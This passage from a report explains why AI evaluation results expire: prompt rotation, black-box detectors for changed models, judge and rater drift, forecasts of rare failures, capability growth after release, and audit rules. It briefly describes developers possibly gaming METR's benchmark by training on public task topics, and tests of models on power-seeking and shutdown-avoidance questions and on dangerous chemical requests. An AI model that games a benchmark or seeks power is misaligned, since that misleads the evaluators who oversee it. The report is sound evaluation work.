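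The choice between fixed, fresh and rotating prompts matters more once people's requests change. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's failure rate rises from 0.43% to 0.63% only because long personal conversations have become more common. Fixed prompts would correctly show that the system hasn't changed, but they would miss the rise in failures among its users. Fresh prompts would show the rise, but not, by themselves, whether the model had got worse. With a rotating set, the repeated prompts would show that the system is the same, so the rise must come from the change in how people use it.

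Fixed prompts also become less useful over time, because they can leak into training data and strong models may eventually solve nearly all of them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a set of tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. Its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, so METR needs longer tasks to measure stronger models.

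A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that a fixed set like this is also easy to game. In 2025, the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, and their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to, though the post doesn't show that any developer did.

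Rotating the prompts makes leakage easier to notice, because the model will start to do better on older prompts than on new ones of similar difficulty. Replacing a quarter of the prompts each month limits each prompt to at most four tests.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

Repeating a full evaluation every day is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that only try to detect whether a model has changed. They work without access to the model's weights. The tester sends the same prompts at two times, measures how much the two sets of replies differ, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

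Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced an influential version. Their measure counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If $k(y, y')$ is that count, the distance between samples $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\text{average } k \text{ within } P + \text{average } k \text{ within } Q - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between } P \text{ and } Q$$

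If two replies from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, and two replies from different samples match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing has changed, replies should match as often between samples as within them, so the distance should be close to zero.

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. The tester pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012. The test requires no assumptions about the distribution of replies.

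In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three quarters of the time. The changes were lower numerical precision and watermarks (hidden patterns that identify text as AI-generated). The test was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

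Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of at most 93 cents per audit. Eleven services gave replies that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to continuous monitoring. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then compares two sets of replies, using the distances between replies within and across the sets, and runs a permutation test.

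Hourly tests with a 5% significance threshold would produce about eight false alarms a week on an unchanged model. Stability Monitor therefore combines the evidence from successive tests using a method that accounts for repeated checking, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on a model they ran themselves. It took one check to detect a switch to a different model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. It took 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, the method flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

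### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduced the cost much further by looking for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They call these border inputs, and their method B3IT. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores and $T$ is the temperature, the model picks the first of the two with probability

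$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

When the top two tokens are exactly tied, the model picks each one 50% of the time. Suppose a small change to the model raises the gap between their logits from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the favored token rises only to 51.2%, which would take thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a few requests are enough. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 5, the model would pick the same token at the low temperature before and after the change, so the change would be undetectable.

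B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose first output token varies. It sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish a reference, then three times each at every later check.

| Method | Requests per check | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | about 250 | 77.4% median power |
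| Stability Monitor | 800 | Four changes found at the next check, one after 18 checks |
| B3IT | 15 | AUC of 0.90 |

The AUC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested different changes. But Chauvin and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing on their own set of small changes. At the price of hourly B3IT checks, about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's rates, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of only 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

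The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirms that in one case the company had redirected an older Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The other seven changes have no such direct confirmation. The 53 services were mostly cheap ones on which the researchers had found border inputs, so the share that changed may be different among other services.

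B3IT has practical limits too. In a larger search, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 services. Two of the remaining services hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see its first token. Border inputs for one model are of little use for another, so the evaluator may have to find new ones after each change.

### Why a detected change may not matter

These methods detect changes in a model's text, but those changes may not affect the behaviour an evaluator cares about. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 even for models given a single step of additional training. Such a step could alter a near-tie between two tokens without noticeably changing how often the model gives dangerous advice.

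Gao and colleagues found that their distance explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services on a set of programming tasks. Some pairs of services produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks and failed in different ways.

A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. If a developer labels a million conversations from each version of the hypothetical assistant, a rise in failures from 0.43% to 0.45% is significant, but few release decisions would depend on it. The developer should first decide how large a change would matter, then check whether the interval for the change includes values that large.

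Such a test can also miss an important change. A new safety filter that blocks only dangerous requests would have no effect on random short prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses Model Equality Testing to check unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it compares. The best use of a cheap detector is therefore to decide when to repeat the full evaluation early, in addition to repeating it on a regular schedule.

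### When the judge changes

A change in the judge can also make a model seem to have changed. With the earlier judge, which wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses, the hypothetical assistant's measured failure rate is 0.93%. If an updated judge wrongly flags only 0.2% of good responses, the measured rate falls to 0.63%. The assistant's failure rate would seem to have dropped by a third, though the true rate is still 0.43%.

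Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it rates, as long as it has the same biases before and after a change, because those biases cancel in the comparison. This is right about constant false alarms, but missed failures still make a change look smaller. If the judge catches a share $r$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good responses, then

$$\text{reported change} = (r - f) \times \text{true change}$$

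Kaplan's judge caught 77% of known harmful medical answers and flagged none of the correct ones. With that judge, a true rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise of 7.7 percentage points.

Even an unchanged judge may make different errors on different versions of a model, for example if the judge tends to approve long replies and an update makes the model's replies longer. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a random sample of replies from both versions would reveal this.

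Evaluators can guard against changes in the judge by saving every reply. When they switch judges, they can run the new one on both the old and new replies and compare only scores from the same judge. Kaplan did this with a second judge that rated saved replies from 1 to 7. An AI judge may itself run on a service that a company changes over time, so it also helps to have the judge rescore a fixed set of old replies at every test.

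### Raters whose standards rise

Human raters also change their standards, and there is no way to save a copy of a rater for later use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Voters there could pick the better of two answers, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions.

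For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Rankings were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

The rise was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so it doesn't come only from new people joining the site. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. A likely explanation is that people had got used to better AI and expected more.

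Harder questions could also produce this pattern, and the data don't include the prompt texts needed to rule that out. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, topic and estimated difficulty, but this made little difference. Among easy English requests alone, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. The method also identifies voters by internet address, so several people may be counted as one voter.

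Across the whole site, the two trends nearly cancelled. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

Keeping some unchanged models in the test lets evaluators correct for such shifts. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes for a product rises from 15% to 21% over four months, while the share for unchanged reference models rises by 7 points. Relative to the old standard, the product has improved by about 1 point. Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 fixed models, using only votes on other models to estimate the shift. It reduced the average false trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

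The correction removes anything that affects all models equally, so it works whether the shift comes from pickier voters or harder questions. For the same reason, the corrected share doesn't measure how satisfied a company's users are now. They may really be less happy with a product that hasn't changed, so a company that wants to know current satisfaction should report the uncorrected share as well.

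### Revised benchmarks and old results

Organisations also correct their benchmarks, and comparing results from before and after a correction can create a false trend. METR found a regularisation mistake in its time-horizon calculations. Regularisation is a technique that keeps a statistical model from fitting its data too closely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.

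The error was larger for recent models, so it also made progress look faster than it was. Comparing a figure published before the correction with one published after it can make progress look slower than it was. Suppose METR had published a horizon of 300 minutes for one model before the correction and 360 minutes for its successor afterwards. The successor's horizon would seem 20% longer, but if the correction lowers the first model's figure to 240 minutes, the real difference is 50%.

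METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also notes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set, and that it measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results from the original and expanded sets separately and links to the data and code, so other people can recalculate the figures with a single method.

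An evaluator can compare models fairly from the saved result of each task if a revision corrects only the statistical analysis, but needs the models' actual answers if it corrects the answer key. Suppose an old model scored 70% on 1,000 questions, and its successor scores 72% after the benchmark's developers correct 50 wrong answers in the key. The old model had answered 40 of those 50 questions correctly without getting credit, and had matched the wrong key on 5 of the others. Rescoring raises the old model's score to 73.5%, so the successor scores 1.5 points lower.

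If the revision changed the questions, rescoring isn't enough. The evaluator has to either run the old model again or compare the models only on the questions that stayed the same.

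## From one test date to a model's lifetime

A developer who has comparable results from several dates can combine them into one rate for a product's whole life. This lifetime rate is the average of each period's failure rate, weighted by how much people used the product in that period:

$$\bar\theta = \sum_t w_t\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the failure rate in period $t$, and $w_t$ is that period's share of all the conversations people ever have with the product.

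Suppose the hypothetical assistant launches with its usual failure rate of 0.43%. An update soon raises that rate, and a later repair lowers it below 0.43%.

| Period | Share of lifetime use | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 10% | 0.43% | 0.04 points |
| After the update | 60% | 0.9% | 0.54 points |
| After the repair | 30% | 0.3% | 0.09 points |
| Whole life | 100% | | 0.67% |

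The launch test was accurate, but it measured a version that caused only 6% of the failures. A new test after the repair would give 0.3%, less than half the lifetime rate. The unweighted average of the three rates, 0.54%, is also too low, because the worst version got the most use.

On launch day, the sampling frame leaves out all later use, which is part of the target population. A developer can't sample future conversations, but can calculate how low their failure rate must be to keep a promise about the model's lifetime rate. To keep the lifetime rate below 0.5%, this developer needs an average failure rate below about 0.51% in the 90% of use still to come. By the time of the repair, the developer can no longer meet this target, because the lifetime rate would be 0.58% even if the repaired version never failed.

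### Accumulated exposure

The number of failures also depends on how long and how widely people use a product. The total is easy to estimate for common failures, but the test may not include any rare and severe ones.

By the rule of three, a million random conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. If the judge catches only half of all failures, that limit doubles to 6,000. To show that a billion conversations would produce fewer than one failure on average, an evaluator would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure.

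A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

OpenAI's work on replaying past conversations has a limit of this kind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at or above a detectable rate of about 0.003%. A behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies without contradicting the hypothesis. That many occurrences might be acceptable if the model were using a search tool oddly, but not if it were giving instructions that help someone make a weapon.

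### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. An input that causes no failure in a test may still come close to causing one. For example, a model may refuse one dangerous request every time and another 999 times in 1,000, and a test that runs each once would probably record two refusals. They therefore estimate each input's failure probability, which they call the elicitation probability and which is $q_v(x)$ in the original formula for prevalence.

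The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs from the same population as the later use.
2. Estimate each input's failure probability $q$, either by running it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write one specific harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$, which rises as $q$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$.
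5. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$. This gives a forecast of the highest score among $n$ inputs, $-(\log n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs produces a line on which one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs then divides $-\log q$ by 1.5, which gives these forecasts:

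| Number of inputs | Failure probability of the worst input |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the evaluator had run each of the 1,000 inputs once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the worst of a million inputs is forecast to fail about once in 15 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which $\log S$ is close to a straight line once the scores are high enough. They also assume that the test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution.

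The same line helps forecast the chance of at least one failure, which can be high even if no single input is very dangerous. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### How accurate these forecasts are

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models that are now old, they used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

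The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

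The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes a single calculation. A real attacker would accept any answer that works, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each request and looked for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. However, they chose substances for which the highest probability in a set of 100 requests was below 0.5, and many of the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would do as well on very rare failures.

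They also ran a test with ordinary instructions instead of attacks. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The gain is small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in a real task.

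The ten highest scores can change a lot from one test sample to the next, which makes individual forecasts unstable. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A developer who goes from 1,000 test inputs to a billion conversations must extrapolate by six, and no experiment has tested the extrapolation over that range. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when people change how they use the model.

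*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why the forecasts fail. Fitting a line to only ten points usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can err in either direction. It can be far too low if later use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one conversation in 10 million is of a type that the hypothetical assistant nearly always fails on. A test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly include none of these, and the scores on the others may not reveal that the type exists.

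Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They also forecast five other WildChat measures, including reply length, and on average the forecasts were too high for four of them. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that several of these measures have a natural ceiling and that the line continues past it, but their checks couldn't confirm this. Because the forecasts can be too low or too high, a developer can't correct them with one fixed safety margin.

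They suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In one experiment, users tried to extract a secret password from a small model, and this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the forecast error also fell, but the models' replies to ordinary requests collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version avoided the collapse and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also produces new weights, so earlier test results no longer describe the model.

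### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Estimating each input's failure probability takes many samples when the probability is tiny. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have about a 5% chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. Each answer is weighted to reflect how likely the original model was to write it, as in the oversampling of risky conversations. This way, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The evaluator needs access to the model's internals to create the unsafe version, so outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models.

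*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of an extreme reply using only the model's replies. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the prompts reach the target severity after three rounds, the estimated probability that a random prompt reaches that severity is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%.

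Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a formula selects the prompts, which are sequences of tokens that don't resemble what people type. The researchers say their probabilities allow controlled comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Capability that grows after release

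People can learn to get more out of a model even if its weights never change. They write better prompts, connect it to more tools, and let it work for longer. A capability test on release day therefore tends to understate what the same weights can do a year later.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token budget affects evaluation results. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this was about 80 times the usual budget. The models could also summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and submit new answers up to 999 times.

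Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (a maths benchmark) and TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) kept rising well beyond the usual computation budgets, while scores on other benchmarks improved less. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate the capability of new generations. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and regard their results as a lower limit on what extra computation can achieve.

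In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. Someone who asks for medical advice gets no such signal, so the scores from those runs don't describe ordinary use. But a hacker can see whether an attack has worked and try again, which makes the feedback realistic for some of the most dangerous uses.

AISI found similar effects. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks, and up to 50 million for some of them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the company Irregular, also recommends large token budgets for measuring recent models' hacking skills.

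As the price of tokens falls, a model can do more on the same budget. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with $10 of tokens per task and 30% with $100. If the price per token drops to a tenth, the model can complete 30% with $10 per task, with no change to its weights.

Better harnesses have a similar effect. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without further training. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same model and reasoning setting. In one version, the software asked the agent to report any difficulty and then let it continue. This version used more computation in every comparison, so the report may have helped mainly by making the model think longer where it was unsure.

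A newer model can also build the harness for an older one. In 72 runs, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write software to help weaker ones with tasks such as tracking what each person in a story believes. The gains were large and reliable, and greatest where the weaker model made errors that software could correct. If this applies more widely, each new release could make older models more capable.

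*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found no trend of stronger models depending less on their harness. Such a trend would make a release-day result last longer. On GAIA's harder tasks, the Opus model was the most sensitive of these models to the choice of harness. Two leading models from other companies didn't benefit, so the effect depends on the model family.

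All of these experiments changed the budget or the harness over a short period. They show how much performance can improve, but not how quickly users will achieve those gains. They also imply that a success remains informative for longer than a failure, because a model that completes a dangerous task will still be able to do so next year with the same weights, while someone may later use a better harness to complete a task the model failed. The provider of a hosted model can respond by adding filters or limiting access, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

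McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the computation allowed, instead of as a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should treat the highest score as a lower limit on the model's capability. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to test with more tokens than most users can afford today and to leave a margin below the danger threshold.

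### How long a result should count

How long a result should be treated as valid depends on what it describes. A score for an open model with stated software and settings can describe that configuration accurately for decades, while a popular chatbot's measured failure rate may be out of date within days.

With fixed intervals, the evaluator repeats the test every month, quarter or year. This is easy to plan and enforce, and it catches changes that nobody announced, including changes in what people ask. Its weakness is the time between tests. If updates arrive at random, with an average of $k$ between tests, the latest result describes the current version for a share of the time equal to

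$$\frac{1-e^{-k}}{k}$$

GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. At that rate, the latest test result would come from the current version 20% of the time with yearly testing, 57% with quarterly testing and 82% with monthly testing. Some updates don't affect the behaviour being tested, so an old result may still be roughly accurate, but the evaluator can't know that without testing again.

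A developer can repeat the evaluation whenever it changes the weights, system prompt, tools or filters, which saves money when nothing has changed. But the developer has to decide which changes count and has an incentive to call a change minor. A cheap compromise is to run a small random part of the test after every change, and the full test if that part shows a difference. Outside evaluators often don't know that anything has changed, though the cheap change detectors that compare a model's replies over time can alert them. Neither announcements nor detectors reveal a change in how people use a product.

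Continuous monitoring measures real traffic, so it reflects changes in both the system and its use. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's developer labels 1,000 random conversations a day. If the failure rate rises from 0.43% to 0.9%, the labeled sample will contain about 63 failures a week instead of about 30, a clear signal. But users have already encountered the failures by then, and only the provider has the logs. Monitoring on this scale is also unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

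Jones and colleagues suggest extending their method by monitoring the highest failure probability among recent inputs and extrapolating from it. This could warn a developer before a serious failure occurs and indicate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would also start from current traffic, so a change in use would be less of a problem. They haven't tested this extension in a live product.

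These approaches work best together. For a hosted assistant, a developer could monitor common failures every day, retest after each significant change, and set an expiry date in case both miss something. Tests for attacks and dangerous capabilities need their own schedule, because ordinary traffic provides little evidence about either.

### When someone else controls the model

A company that builds on another company's model can't choose when the model changes. Facchini argues that audit evidence about such a model expires when the provider changes it, whether or not the audited problem goes away. Neither the company nor a regulator can tell from the audit report that the evidence has expired, and the old result still carries the same model name.

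The argument depends on whether a bias belongs to one model or is common to many models trained on similar data, and on whether the organisation responsible for a decision controls the model that helps to make it. The hardest case is a widespread bias in a model that someone else controls. In that case the bias persists, but its size was measured on a model that may no longer exist.

Facchini's 13-month comparison of investment decisions fits this description, since the preference for elite universities persisted but its size changed. It also shows that an expired result can be useful. Someone who read the 2025 audit in 2026 would have been right to expect the same preference, but couldn't have relied on the exact figure. Facchini developed most of the theory after collecting the 2025 data and the first 2026 data, and says the comparisons are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it.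 The argument doesn't apply to a company that runs an open model on its own computers, because the company decides when to change the model.

Facchini proposes two remedies: auditors could test every successive model from a provider, which would produce evidence about the whole series, or regulators could require providers to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable, and state in every response which model produced it. The second remedy would help any evaluator, but the population of users can change even if the model stays the same.

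Facchini also describes how two existing laws deal with time. One of them, New York City's Local Law 144, has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. The result counts as evidence for up to a year. A provider may replace the model behind a hiring tool several times within that fixed interval. None of the notice periods Facchini found in providers' documents covers a full year.

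The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a conformity assessment and monitoring after release. Under Article 72, the company that offers a high-risk system has to monitor it throughout its lifetime, even if the system is built on another company's general-purpose model. The system's company may have no control over that model, and Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to it. The company therefore isn't guaranteed a warning before the model changes, which is the most likely cause of the problems it has to monitor for. Facchini proposes contract terms on notice and stability, and a duty to repeat an audit when the model's provider announces that it will retire the model.

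### What a report has to record

The report has to identify the inputs, the system and the measurement so that readers can date the result and repeat it. The table gives a possible record for the hypothetical assistant.

| Fact to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand and target period | Share of consumer conversations with at least one failure, October to December 2026 |
| Source and dates of inputs | Conversation log for 1–28 September, without deleted chats or attachments |
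| Selection and weights | 5,060 short chats, 2,980 coding tasks and 1,960 long conversations, random within each group; weights of 80%, 15% and 5% |
| Dates of the runs | 5–11 October, in random order |
| Model | Name requested, name in each response, checkpoint and server fingerprint where available |
| Rest of the system | Full system prompt, tools, memory, safety filters and hosting company |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, token budget and number of attempts |
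| Missing or unreadable runs | 40 timeouts, of which 34 succeeded on a second try and 6 count as failures |
| Judge | Name, version, instructions and error rates on a human-labelled sample |
| Result | 0.43%, with a standard error of 0.05 points |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or any earlier change to the weights, system prompt, tools or filters |

The model name in a request is not enough to identify the model that responds, because a provider may redirect the request to another model. Saving the name in every response, as Facchini did in 2026, helps detect a redirect, but not a change the provider makes without altering the name.

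The rule for handling answers in the wrong format can also affect the result. In Facchini's study, 251 of 248,400 responses didn't follow the required format. One model's misformatted responses were concentrated among certain kinds of founder and certain hours of the day, so dropping them could have biased its results. A fixed rule recovered all 251, and publishing that rule lets other researchers apply it to new data.

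A "token budget" needs a definition as well. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens but not the judge's. They ran at most 100 tasks from each of the five main benchmarks, and warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with published ones. A reader who saw only a benchmark's name and a percentage would miss both facts.

The evaluator should save every prompt, reply and label, along with the time of each run. If the prompts have to stay private, the report can include a cryptographic hash of the prompt file. This short code is calculated from the file's contents and changes if even one letter of the file changes. When the evaluator repeats the test a year later, an outside auditor with access to the file can check that the prompts are the same.
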